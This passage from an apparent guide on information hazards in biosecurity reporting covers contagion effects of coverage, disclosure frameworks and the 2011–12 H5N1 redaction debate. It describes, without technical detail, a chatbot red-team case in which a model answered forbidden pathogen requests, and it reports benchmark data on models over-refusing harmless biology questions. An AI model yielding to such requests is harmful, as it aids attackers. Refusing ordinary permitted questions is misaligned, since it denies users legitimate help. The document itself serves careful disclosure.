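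Hijacking was unusually easy to copy at the time. Airlines did not yet search every passenger, and a would-be hijacker needed little more than a ticket and a convincing threat. Successful hijackers also received a visible reward, which readers could want even if they didn't share the hijackers' cause.

The evidence on mass shootings is less clear. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) used a model of how disease spreads, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. It estimated that each mass killing with firearms led to at least 0.3 more, with the added risk lasting 13 days on average. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found no contagion, but Towers replied that their grouping of the dates had hidden it.

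Shootings can also cluster for reasons unrelated to the news. The criminologist James Alan Fox pointed out to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, that school shootings happen only when schools are open. In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021) modelled shootings and news reports together and found that shootings strongly affected the amount of news, but the news had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards.

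In *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, Jetter and Walker (2022) used the disaster method and reached the opposite conclusion. An earlier version of the paper found that more coverage on ABC's evening news led to more mass shootings over the next four to ten days. The method had failed for ABC in the al-Qaeda study. Jetter and Walker also found that shootings became more likely after anniversaries of the deadliest past ones. The anniversaries matter because nothing new happens on those days except that people, and often news programmes, remember an old attack.

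Some shooters do copy others. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) cites research on shooters who took an earlier shooter as a role model. Nearly 80 per cent of them attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. Diouane and Silver suggest that mass shootings may be less prone to quick imitation because they require planning and preparation. A study that looks only at the two weeks after an attack would miss almost all of these cases, so finding no short-term rise in attacks does not prove that coverage did no harm.

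Heavy coverage sometimes seems to do good. *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* (2026) examines what happened after the 2023 murder of Giulia Cecchettin, an Italian student, received enormous publicity. The researchers found no rise in killings of women. If anything the number fell, although mostly within the range that chance would explain. The attention also led more women across the country to report violence, and relatives and friends may have become better at recognising warning signs.

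### Anthrax hoaxes

The closest thing to a wave of imitation in biology was a wave of empty threats. American officials began warning loudly about biological terrorism in the late 1990s. In November 1997 William Cohen, the defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar on television to illustrate the danger of anthrax. The following February, the FBI arrested a man near Las Vegas on suspicion of carrying anthrax for use as a weapon, and news programmes covered the arrest heavily until tests showed the material was a harmless vaccine strain.

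Hoaxes multiplied over the following months. Between late October and late December 1998, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received reports of anthrax letters sent to clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee, and of further threats in California. All were false, but people who had opened a letter had to undergo decontamination or take antibiotics until laboratories could rule out anthrax. In autumn 2001 someone mailed real anthrax, killing five people, and a much larger wave of hoaxes and false alarms followed.

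The timing of the hoaxes alone can't prove that publicity caused them. Publicity is a plausible cause, since few people would have thought of an anthrax threat before they heard about anthrax on the news. But the same warnings led police and health officials to look harder for such threats and record more of them, so part of the rise may have come from better counting.

Whatever its exact size, the wave of hoaxes shows that publicity can quickly produce imitators who need no scientific skill, because a hoaxer only has to mail a letter. By contrast, the FBI eventually concluded that the sender of the real anthrax letters in 2001 was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. If that is right, he had the training and access long before the news took up the subject.

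### Did public warnings interest al-Qaeda?

Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, made the best-known case that public warnings can invite the threat they describe. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), published by the US Army War College, he argued that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism for years and that their constant talk of it had helped interest terrorists in biological weapons.

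His most striking evidence came from al-Qaeda. After the fall of Kabul in 2001, a Wall Street Journal reporter bought a computer that the group's leaders had used. It held an April 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, proposed work on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly saying that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

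Researchers rarely find an attacker explaining in private where an idea came from, and the explanation in this memo is almost exactly what the theory of attention hazards would predict. But it is one man's account, written to persuade a colleague, and al-Qaeda had other reasons to be interested. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and in late 1998 bin Laden publicly called it a religious duty to acquire such weapons. Lewis and colleagues therefore go somewhat beyond the evidence when they state flatly that al-Qaeda began its biological programme because American officials seemed worried. The warnings probably helped turn a general interest into a specific project.

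That project never produced a biological attack. The warnings gave al-Qaeda an idea and a belief that the work would be easy, but not the skill to do it.

### From common attacks to rare ones

Jetter's 1.4 attacks per article cannot be applied to biological weapons. The figure comes from countries where armed groups were already attacking, often several times a week, and most attacks were fairly small. Such groups can bring forward an ambush or add a bombing within days. Nobody could prepare a biological attack in a week in response to a news article, and the extra attacks in the al-Qaeda study were of kinds that are easy to plan. In Active Site's laboratory trial, few beginners finished the core tasks even with a laboratory and materials provided, which gives some idea of the difference in difficulty.

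Biological attacks are also so rare that it is almost impossible to determine statistically whether news coverage encourages them. Even if alarming stories doubled the yearly chance of an attack, researchers might wait decades for enough cases to detect the increase. A doubling could matter a great deal if one attack might kill thousands of people, but barely at all if the starting chance is tiny and most attempts fail. The studies of conventional violence cannot show which is true.

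There is some reason to expect publicity to have different effects in the short and long term. It could quickly lead to more hoaxes, more threats and more curious questions to chatbots, because these take almost no effort. Over years, it could persuade a few people or groups to try biological weapons. The eight-year gap between shooters and their role models makes this slower effect plausible, and the Zawahiri memo is the best evidence for it. Chatbots could shorten the delay if they make biological weapons easier to develop.

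A story's prominence probably matters more than its existence, because Jetter measured the amount of attention. As Our World in Data points out, the attacks that kill the most people already get the most coverage. If groups compete through deadliness, as Beckmann and colleagues suspect, then a front-page story about how many people an imagined pathogen could kill advertises the deadliness they are competing over. A technical report read by a few hundred specialists carries less of this risk.

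The case against repetition is also fairly good, though the evidence is scattered. Zawahiri's complaint was about repeated warnings, and Jetter and Walker found that even the anniversary of an old shooting was followed by new ones. Al-Qaeda also repeatedly heard that the weapons were easy to make. Stories saying that anyone with a chatbot can now build one repeat this claim, which laboratory results so far do not support. Reporting accurately how often people fail is better journalism and gives attackers less encouragement.

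Failure may also be the most useful thing to report about attackers. Holden found that only successful hijackings inspired others. Mohiyeddini summarises suicide research with a similar pattern, in which deaths rose after reports that described a method and fell after reports of people coping. A would-be poisoner whom the police caught after months of useless work is a poor role model, but he becomes a more attractive one if the story calls him a mastermind, prints his photograph and dwells on how many people he might have killed.

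## Deciding which details to leave out

A draft story about a chatbot and a pathogen probably contains dozens of facts, most of which would not help anyone cause harm. An editor can identify the few that might and decide whether to print each one as it stands, replace it with something more general, pass it privately to someone who can act on it, or omit it. The choice is therefore not limited to running or killing the whole story.

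The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, gave scientists similar advice in *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools from its 2007 framework. It said that restriction should be a rare exception and that scientists could change a paper's content, delay it, or limit who receives it, rather than simply publishing or withholding it.

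### Why openness and secrecy are not one scale

Lewis and colleagues argue that moving towards either openness or secrecy can backfire, which is one reason they reject the idea of finding the right point on a scale between the two. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, they convinced Japan that such weapons must be useful, and Japan began its own programme even though nobody had leaked anything.

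One proposal is to ask how much a disclosure helps people with good intentions and how much it helps people with bad ones, then choose the version that gives the first group the greatest advantage over the second. Two versions of a story can be about equally open and still differ in whom they help. Naming the company responsible for a faulty chatbot mostly helps people who want the fault fixed, while quoting the chatbot's answer at length mostly helps people who want to use that answer.

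Deciding what to leave out also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a mouse virus they had altered killed vaccinated animals. Readers worried that someone could do the same to smallpox, a related virus. The Australian government thought publication was safer, because another group might make the same change without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper could only help an attacker, while other experts credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues don't settle the dispute, but they argue that the reasons for publishing have to be unusually good when the worst case is a smallpox virus that vaccines can't stop. They lean towards at least limited disclosure of a toxin discovered in 2013, because its worst case was a terror weapon that would be hard to spread widely.

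Some details can do harm whether a writer publishes them or leaves them out. In the debate over the H5N1 bird flu papers, Lewis and colleagues count nature as a bad actor, because secrecy that hinders a terrorist also hinders the people watching for a natural pandemic.

### Six questions for each detail

**Is it new?** Lewis and colleagues reserve the highest level of concern for information that adds a lot to what is already widely available. If a specialist confirms that a method from an obscure paper would work, that confirmation is new information, even though the method was already published.

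Whether to leave out a fact depends partly on how easily a reader could find it. It may be on the first page of a web search, in a specialist journal, or only in somebody's notebook. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for newcomers to the field, treat well-known facts as generally safe to discuss. They are more careful with public but obscure facts, because repeating them creates an attention hazard.

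**How specific is it?** A reader learns almost nothing from the phrase "a production step" but may learn a great deal from an exact quantity. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for money, equipment or skill, so a rough description of a shortcut may help an attacker more than a precise description of the usual method. They also advise looking ahead, because a technique that only a few laboratories can afford today may soon be cheap, and newspaper archives last for decades.

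**Does it join up scattered facts?** Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece matters less when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece might be a practical lab skill rather than an experimental result. NSABB wanted scientists to ask whether someone would have to combine a finding with other information to do harm, and whether that information was available. An article that gathers harmless facts from several sources can therefore be more dangerous than any one source. Chatbot transcripts are a particular problem because the chatbot has already gathered the facts.

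**Who gains more from the detail, defenders or attackers?** It helps to name the defenders and ask whether they would learn the detail from a newspaper. A company, for example, can learn about a fault by phone instead. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that specific biological weaknesses are often much harder to patch than software, and that many good defences, such as cleaner indoor air and better masks, work against a wide range of diseases. Defenders may therefore gain less from learning about a specific threat than a worried writer expects.

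**Does the public point hold without the detail?** Before sorting the details, the writer can put the point into one sentence, then reread it without the detail. If the point still holds and the answer to any of the other questions was worrying, the detail can go. If it doesn't hold, more general wording may preserve it.

Lewis and colleagues favor caution when a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating a catastrophe is worse than overestimating one. NSABB favors openness by default. Writers can reasonably combine the two by leaving out technical details such as quantities unless there is a reason to include them, and keeping other details, such as dates and company names, unless there is a reason to remove them.

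### Scoring a whole project

Researchers can start identifying hazardous details before they have results. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out a procedure for the Meselson Center, the part of the research organisation RAND that works on biological threats. A project leader fills in a ten-question form along with the proposal, usually in less than half an hour. It covers what hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm might be, and what benefits would be lost if nobody did or published the work.

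The team fills in a longer form of 16 questions within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the halfway point, when it has a better idea of what it is finding. It fills in both forms again before publication, and managers compare the new answers with the old ones. For difficult cases, managers can call in a review body that includes outside experts, but it only advises them.

On the longer form, researchers score the likelihood of harm and the seriousness of the consequences from 1 to 5. The average scores place the project on a five-by-five grid with four levels of risk, and each level has a usual response:

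- At low risk, the team carries on as normal.
- At intermediate risk, it publishes without the hazardous parts, such as the methods or sensitive data.
- At high risk, it does the research but shares the results only with people who need them.
- At critical risk, it doesn't do the research.

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences lands at intermediate risk.

The grid is crude, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. It can give the same score to a one-in-10,000 chance and a one-in-100 chance. If the event would kill a million people, the first chance means 100 expected deaths and the second means 10,000. The researchers recommend calculating the risk directly in such cases. The scores are also guesses, often by scientists who know their own subject but not how attackers behave. RAND staff tried the questions on invented scenarios and real projects, which shows that people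 can use the forms but not that the forms prevent harm.

The framework also assesses whole projects, while an editor has to judge individual sentences, and a newsroom on deadline won't answer 26 questions. Its practice of repeating the assessment is still useful. A reporter can check the details when pitching the story, after finishing the reporting, and again on the finished page, where someone else may have added a headline, caption or photograph that restores a deleted detail.

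### Keeping the forbidden list short

People who look for dangerous details tend to flag too many. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the effects in one community. Junior people defer to senior ones without knowing their reasons, and advocates can't fully explain the policies they recommend, which makes outsiders suspicious. A sympathetic professor couldn't understand how the community expected to solve a problem if it couldn't discuss the problem's nature.

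One remedy is to define the dangerous part narrowly. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, did this for chatbots. They work mostly at SecureBio, and their test measures which biology questions AI models refuse. Specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions, and reviewers had to agree on each one. The questions fall into three sets:

- 249 cover a narrow group of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for ordinary users.
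- 149 cover dual-use research. Verified scientists should be able to get answers.
- 144 cover related biology, including questions that sound alarming but ask only for general or well-known information. Models should always answer these.

Separating the sets shows how many harmless questions an overly cautious model refuses. Of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most questions in the two restricted sets, 96.4 per cent. But it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 per cent. Its mistaken refusals clustered in subjects close to the dangerous ones. Greater safety doesn't always bring so many mistaken refusals. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, its refusals in the restricted sets had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, and the share of harmless questions it answered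 had barely changed.

For a writer, too, the largest category should be ordinary biology, such as how vaccines work or why laboratories have safety levels, and all of it can be included. The middle category, dual-use details, is harder. A chatbot company can try to verify that a user is a scientist, and a research group can use tiered access, but anyone can buy a newspaper. Newspapers should probably leave out dual-use details unless they can't make the point of public interest without them. Specialists would also draw the lines in different places, as Marshall and colleagues admit.

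Marshall and colleagues also had to decide which details of their own findings to withhold. Of the restricted questions that the four most cautious models should have refused but answered, more than 40 per cent came from a single subject. The researchers published that fact but replaced the subject's name with a code, so readers learn that companies have a gap to close but not where it is.

### Why one person should not decide alone

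Suppose ten researchers have separately found the same weakness, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each thinks hard about whether to release it but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that someone makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, and a larger group is likely to contain someone more optimistic, even if nobody is reckless or selfish. The 65 per cent figure assumes that the ten people judge independently. If they all relied on one adviser, they would tend to be right or wrong together,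 and the figure would fall towards 10 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues use journalism as one of their examples, since information becomes public as soon as one outlet decides to run it. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments were thought to know, and published it as a protest against nuclear secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raised the same worry about biotechnology, where one scientist out of 100 might go ahead with research that the other 99 would leave alone.

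People in this position can share what they know, demand a wider margin of safety before acting, or agree to follow a vote. In the paper's simple model, each person in a group of four should go ahead only if the benefits seem to exceed the harms by at least about as much as a typical error of judgement. If the ten researchers needed six votes to release their finding, the chance of a wrong release would drop from 65 per cent to about one in 7,000, again assuming independent judgements.

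Before printing a doubtful technical detail, a reporter can find out whether other people have it and have chosen to withhold it. The reporter can describe it in general terms to a few people who know the subject and have nothing to gain from the answer. If most of them would leave it out, the reporter should too, even if their reasons seem weak. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought."

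One objection is that such a rule favours silence. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already stop most people from acting alone, so they hardly need another reason. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. A reader's comment on the essay adds that the model assumes everyone acts for the common good, which is doubtful when the leaked papers expose the voters' own conduct. An employee who polled colleagues at an AI company could face the same problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggest including outsiders in the real or imagined vote.

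Consultation can also suppress useful information. Suppose each of ten advisers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful report, and one objection is enough to stop it. The chance of suppressing the report is about 65 per cent. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, described a milder version of this problem. Experts reviewing a report on gaps in DNA screening disagreed widely, and the least tolerant of risk tended to have the most influence, because information was removed until every reviewer was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale had asked reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily. Advisers should therefore have to explain who could use a detail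 and what else that person would need to cause harm, and none should have a veto.

The objection is a good one when editors are deciding whether to run a story, but it is much weaker when they are deciding whether to include a technical step. The contents of the documents Ellsberg leaked were what the public needed to know, which is almost never true of a chatbot's instructions. Editors can also add a detail after a story runs, but they can't take back one they have already published.

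### One story, sorted

Suppose a microbiologist gives a newspaper her conversations with a popular chatbot. She made 20 requests that the company's published rules forbid, and the chatbot refused 17 of them. Two outside specialists read the other three answers and thought one was accurate enough to worry them. This matters to the public because the chatbot sometimes answered requests the company had promised it would refuse.

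| Detail | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Print | Readers can't hold an unnamed company to its promise. |
| Model version | Print, once the company has had time to respond | Nobody can check the claim without it, but it also points to a product with an open fault. |
| Date of the tests | Print | Companies change their safeguards, so an undated result soon means little. |
| Number of requests and refusals | Print | Three failures in 20 is a different story from 20 in 20. |
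| Nature of the failure | Generalise | "It answered requests that its rules forbid" is enough. Saying which approach worked would help others repeat it. |
| Named agent | Generalise to "a pathogen" | The name would single out one choice among many, and the point survives without it. |
| Wording of the prompt | Pass on privately to the company | Its engineers may need the wording to find the fault. A reader could only reuse it. |
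| Technical step | Omit | The transcript joins it to other steps, and a specialist has vouched for it. |

The model version is the hardest detail to decide on. If the company has been told about the fault and still hasn't fixed it, the reporter might write "one of its current models" and give the exact version later. Leaving out the technical step is an easier decision than it looks. The chatbot may well have taken the step from a published paper, but the article would add an expert's opinion that it works, which the paper may not have included.

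If the company keeps records, its staff may be able to find the prompt from the account name and the time of the conversation, so nobody has to make another copy by emailing the whole transcript.

The published paragraph might read: "In October a microbiologist sent the company's chatbot 20 requests that company rules require it to refuse. It refused 17. Two specialists read the other three answers and said one was accurate enough to cause concern. We have left out the organism, the wording of the requests and the technical content."

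These decisions are specific to this story. If the article were about a government that had let its stock of a vaccine run out, the agent's name would be part of what the public needed to know, and the newspaper would print it.

### How the sorting goes wrong

A hazardous detail can be public and still obscure, like a sentence in a forgotten thesis. Writers who keep a detail because it is already public, which is the most common excuse, should be able to say where an ordinary reader would have come across it and whether it appeared there with the other details in the draft.

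A similar argument is that somebody else will publish the information anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that this may not happen for years. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and would become widely known in ten years. Publishing it today would give attackers 30 years to use it instead of 20, raising its contribution from 5 to 7.5 per cent of the original total risk. (The guidance calls this 2.5 percentage points of added risk, which would be a much larger increase unless catastrophe were already certain.) The figures are invented, but they show that withholding information can be worthwhile even if it will eventually become public.

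Readers may also be able to work out a missing detail from the clues that remain. An article may withhold the name of a pathogen but mention the symptoms it causes, the specialist's narrow field and the laboratory where she works. Two newspapers may cover the same transcript and each omit what the other prints. Writers can test an edited draft by asking a trusted specialist who hasn't seen the original to fill the gaps. A chatbot is a poor substitute, because pasting the draft into it creates another copy and a record of the question. Black bars and phrases like "a crucial missing ingredient" show readers where to look, so it is usually better to rewrite the sentence in a way that doesn't make the omission obvious.

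The third failure is too much caution, which is harder to notice because it looks responsible. The scientists who announced the new toxin in 2013 withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was thought to work against it. As a result, fewer laboratories could develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. The scientists seem to have acted in good faith, but their alarming claim went unchecked for longer than it should have.

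*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests, observes that many companies' reports on their AI models give too little information about how the tests worked and what the results meant. Some of these omissions are legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that information hazards, and laws and treaties on weapons, limit what researchers can test or publish. But an outsider can't tell whether a company left out a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes that a committee with an independent reviewer and an outside expert approve each restriction, and that researchers disclose that they restricted information and give the basic reason.

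A newspaper can do a smaller version of this by telling readers what kind of detail it withheld, why, and who outside the newsroom saw the full material. It should print almost everything about how strong the evidence is, including failed attempts, comparison groups and specialists who disagreed, because none of that helps an attacker. Reporters can also ask whether they would have withheld the same detail if it had made the story stronger.

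## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In the best-known attempt to decide which details of a biology paper the public should see, expert advisers reversed their advice in just over three months. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. But about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it had died, and health officials feared that it might one day spread like ordinary flu. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made it spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted one to *Nature*.

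The experiments were over, so the decision was what information to share and with whom. The editors could publish the papers in full, publish them with parts removed, or reject them. The US government could advise the editors but could not stop them from publishing, and NSABB could only advise the government.

### The order of events

Fouchier presented his team's results at a flu conference in Malta on 12 September 2011, before NSABB had read about them. He called them "very bad news", and three publications reported the story that month. In October the government asked NSABB to assess both papers. In late November Fouchier told a reporter from *Science* that the team's virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

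NIH announced the board's advice on 20 December, in a statement collected with the other official documents in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). NSABB had voted unanimously that the papers should give their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the authors to better explain the purpose of the research and the safety measures. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors. Officials said they were working on a secure way to share the full details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

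Ten days later the World Health Organization (WHO) raised a separate worry, that the dispute could undo new rules on sharing flu samples. Countries send samples to foreign laboratories on the understanding that they will share in the benefits, and WHO's members had agreed on the rules only that May, after years of negotiation.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. NIH and other American agencies observed it too. Eleven days later 22 members of NSABB set out their reasons in *Science*. One of them was David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later told The New York Times about a chatbot's attack plan.

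WHO then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including scientists involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not workable for these two papers and preferred full publication, once a plan for explaining the studies to the public was ready and the safety questions had been reviewed.

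The health department called NSABB back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March to review revised versions of the papers. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification. On 20 April Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced that the health secretary had accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June. The research pause lasted longer than the argument over the papers. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the scientists ended it a year after announcing it.

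### Why the board changed its mind

After its March meeting, NSABB explained its reasoning in *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The board favored openness by default. It would restrict a finding only if someone could directly misuse it to create a significant risk in the near term, or if the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify publishing. In December every member had wanted the papers restricted, but by the end of March 12 of the 18 voting members no longer wanted to restrict even the more worrying one.

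Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers and explained their data in person, and the majority concluded that the new versions would not let anyone do harm soon. Their condition was that nothing be added to Fouchier's paper that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread between mammals. The six dissenters had read the same text and heard the same explanations, but they disagreed about what the experiment had produced and thought Fouchier's revised paper already contained enough to be misused. They were less worried by Kawaoka's.

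The benefits also looked larger than they had in December. Unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in nature persuaded most of the board's members that the exact findings could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains and help governments choose vaccines to stockpile. They also feared that the United States would seem to be hiding useful knowledge from the countries where H5N1 was killing people and poultry, and that those countries would then stop cooperating. The board had a classified security briefing as well, but outsiders can't tell how much it influenced the decision.

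Then there was the matter of who would get the missing pages. The secure system that officials had been working on in December still did not exist three months later. The Geneva meeting had gone through what it would take: somebody would have to decide who qualified, some organisation would have to run the scheme, and dozens of laboratories across the world would have to keep the material secret. The participants thought this impossible at short notice. NSABB didn't list the missing system among the majority's reasons for publishing these papers. It did call the need for one critical, because it expected other findings soon that nobody should publish widely. Without it, though, a redacted paper would have kept the details from defenders as well as attackers, which is a much worse bargain than the one officials had described in December. (A tiered-access scheme for sensitive biological data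 did appear in 2025.)

In a letter to NIH that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, a board member and infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to get the result they wanted. NIH officials said they had asked the board to consider revised papers, not to reconsider its advice. Pressure of that kind would not make the majority's reasons wrong, but it is a reason to examine each one separately.

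### The argument for redaction

The board argued in *Science* that the details would help an attacker, that the harm could be enormous, and that the general result alone would give the public most of the benefit. People disputed all three claims for months.

The board members wrote that the methods would help "some person, organization, or government" develop a similar virus for harm. The Geneva participants replied that both teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. That reply is fair for specialists but weaker for everyone else, and even a specialist saves a good deal of time by learning that a particular approach has worked. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* also records the board's secondary concern that other scientists might repeat the experiments and have an accident, since *Nature* and *Science* reach laboratories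 everywhere.

The members asked whether a virus made this way could cause a pandemic deadlier than the one of 1918. Kawaoka answered in *Nature* in January that the Wisconsin virus had not killed any of the ferrets it infected, and that current vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. In April Fouchier told a meeting at the Royal Society in London that H5N1 did not kill 60 per cent of the people it infected. That figure comes only from confirmed cases, so it leaves out anyone who had a mild illness and never saw a doctor.

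Supporters of redaction thought this missed the point. Several board members told *Science* that the virus's new ability to spread in another kind of animal was reason enough to hesitate, however sick the animals became. Flu viruses often become more or less dangerous as they adapt to a new host. A virus also needn't kill 60 per cent of its victims to be a catastrophe, since the 1918 flu is usually thought to have killed a few per cent.

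The board was still debating whether the general result would be enough after it had more or less exhausted the other claims. The members argued that governments would learn from a headline finding that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, and that this was most of what society needed to prepare. Laboratories that monitor flu said they needed to know what to look for. The six dissenters wrote that the virus might not evolve in nature as it had in the laboratory, so watching closely for these particular findings might distract people from the changes that mattered. They also thought existing surveillance was too poor to spot a highly transmissible strain before it had spread.

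This weakens the majority's position but does not refute it. The details had some value for judging strains that laboratories had already collected and for choosing vaccines, but less for early warning.

### The argument for publishing everything

Supporters of full publication argued that it would help surveillance, that it was fair to the countries that had supplied virus samples, and that other researchers need the methods to check a result and build on it.

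Many scientists feared the precedent more than the loss of these details. The board admitted that its recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. In *Science versus Spin*, Sandman (2012), a consultant who had worked with government agencies on flu communication for more than a decade, saw the advice as a one-off because H5N1 looked uniquely threatening. Scientists who regularly published on H5N1 would be unlikely to see it that way. The advice was non-binding, and an author was free to put the paper on the web, but few would want to after a leading journal had withdrawn its acceptance at a government's request.

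WHO's main concern was fairness. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, NSABB's chair responded that the board did not mean to keep the information from people with a legitimate need, or to let the United States dominate a global problem. The chair was probably sincere, but keeping this promise depended on a distribution system the government had not yet built.

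Sandman noticed that some supporters of publication made two conflicting claims. They said H5N1 wasn't especially dangerous, so nobody need worry about accidents or attackers, but they also said the papers had to come out because they might help avert a horrific pandemic. If the virus is mild, publishing has less benefit as well as less risk.

The claim that redaction is futile, because experts can fill in the gaps, also conflicts with the claim that it is harmful, because experts will lack the details. The two can be partly reconciled, since filling the gaps might take a laboratory months. A surveillance laboratory with a backlog of samples doesn't have that time, but a patient, well-funded attacker might. Redaction would then be a poor defence against hostile governments and would hinder everyone monitoring the virus, though it could still work against less capable attackers, who are more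 numerous.

When Collins announced the government's decision, he cited the information's value to public health and the board's finding that the revised papers did not seem to enable direct misuse. That finding depended heavily on exactly what the experiments had done, which had become surprisingly hard to establish.

### How the scientists described their own work

In the September reports from Malta, Fouchier said the virus spread between ferrets as efficiently as seasonal flu, and *New Scientist* reported that it killed the ferrets. In November Erasmus Medical Center posted a Q&A that began by saying bird flu spread more easily among humans than people had thought, although nobody had tested it on humans. Sandman's wife and colleague Jody Lanard wrote to the website, the press office and finally Fouchier suggesting a correction, but got no reply. The sentence disappeared around the time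 *Science* published the paper. In January, after touring the laboratory with Fouchier, ABC News reported that all 40 ferrets had died.

Then, on 29 February 2012, Fouchier gave a different account on a panel of the American Society for Microbiology. Fouchier said that the virus spread less efficiently than the 2009 swine flu, that none of the ferrets that caught it from another ferret had died, and that most of them had barely been ill. Fouchier did not present this as a change, and said in an interview a few weeks later that many press quotations were wrong and that the original manuscript had contained the same information.

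Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board who had read the original manuscript, disagreed publicly. He told *Science* that the paper had led members to believe that the virus was also lethal when it passed from one ferret to another. Sandman could find nobody who had read that version or heard the Malta talk and come away with the opposite impression.

Sandman infers, and says he is inferring, that Fouchier first wanted to attract interest and later wanted to calm people down so that the paper could be published. There is no recording of the talk, and the journal never published the first version. Reporters do copy each other's mistakes, but the alarming account circulated in several publications for five months without a correction from Fouchier or Erasmus, whose own press release had encouraged it.

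Sandman's criticism of the other experts, on both sides, is better documented. He lists three technical questions: how well ferrets predict what flu will do in people, how many mild human cases of H5N1 had gone uncounted, and whether a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had escaped from a laboratory. The questions are unrelated, and an honest expert could easily give a reassuring answer to one and a worrying answer to another. Yet Sandman seldom came across anyone whose answers he could not have predicted from their view on publication.

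NSABB reversed its position after judging an alarming account in December and a calmer one in March. Outsiders can't compare the two manuscripts to see how much the revision clarified the facts and how much it only changed the wording. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* notes that The New York Times ran an editorial headlined "an engineered doomsday". Such coverage contained no methods, but it still created an idea hazard and an attention hazard, which redacting the papers could not have undone.

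### The Dutch export licence

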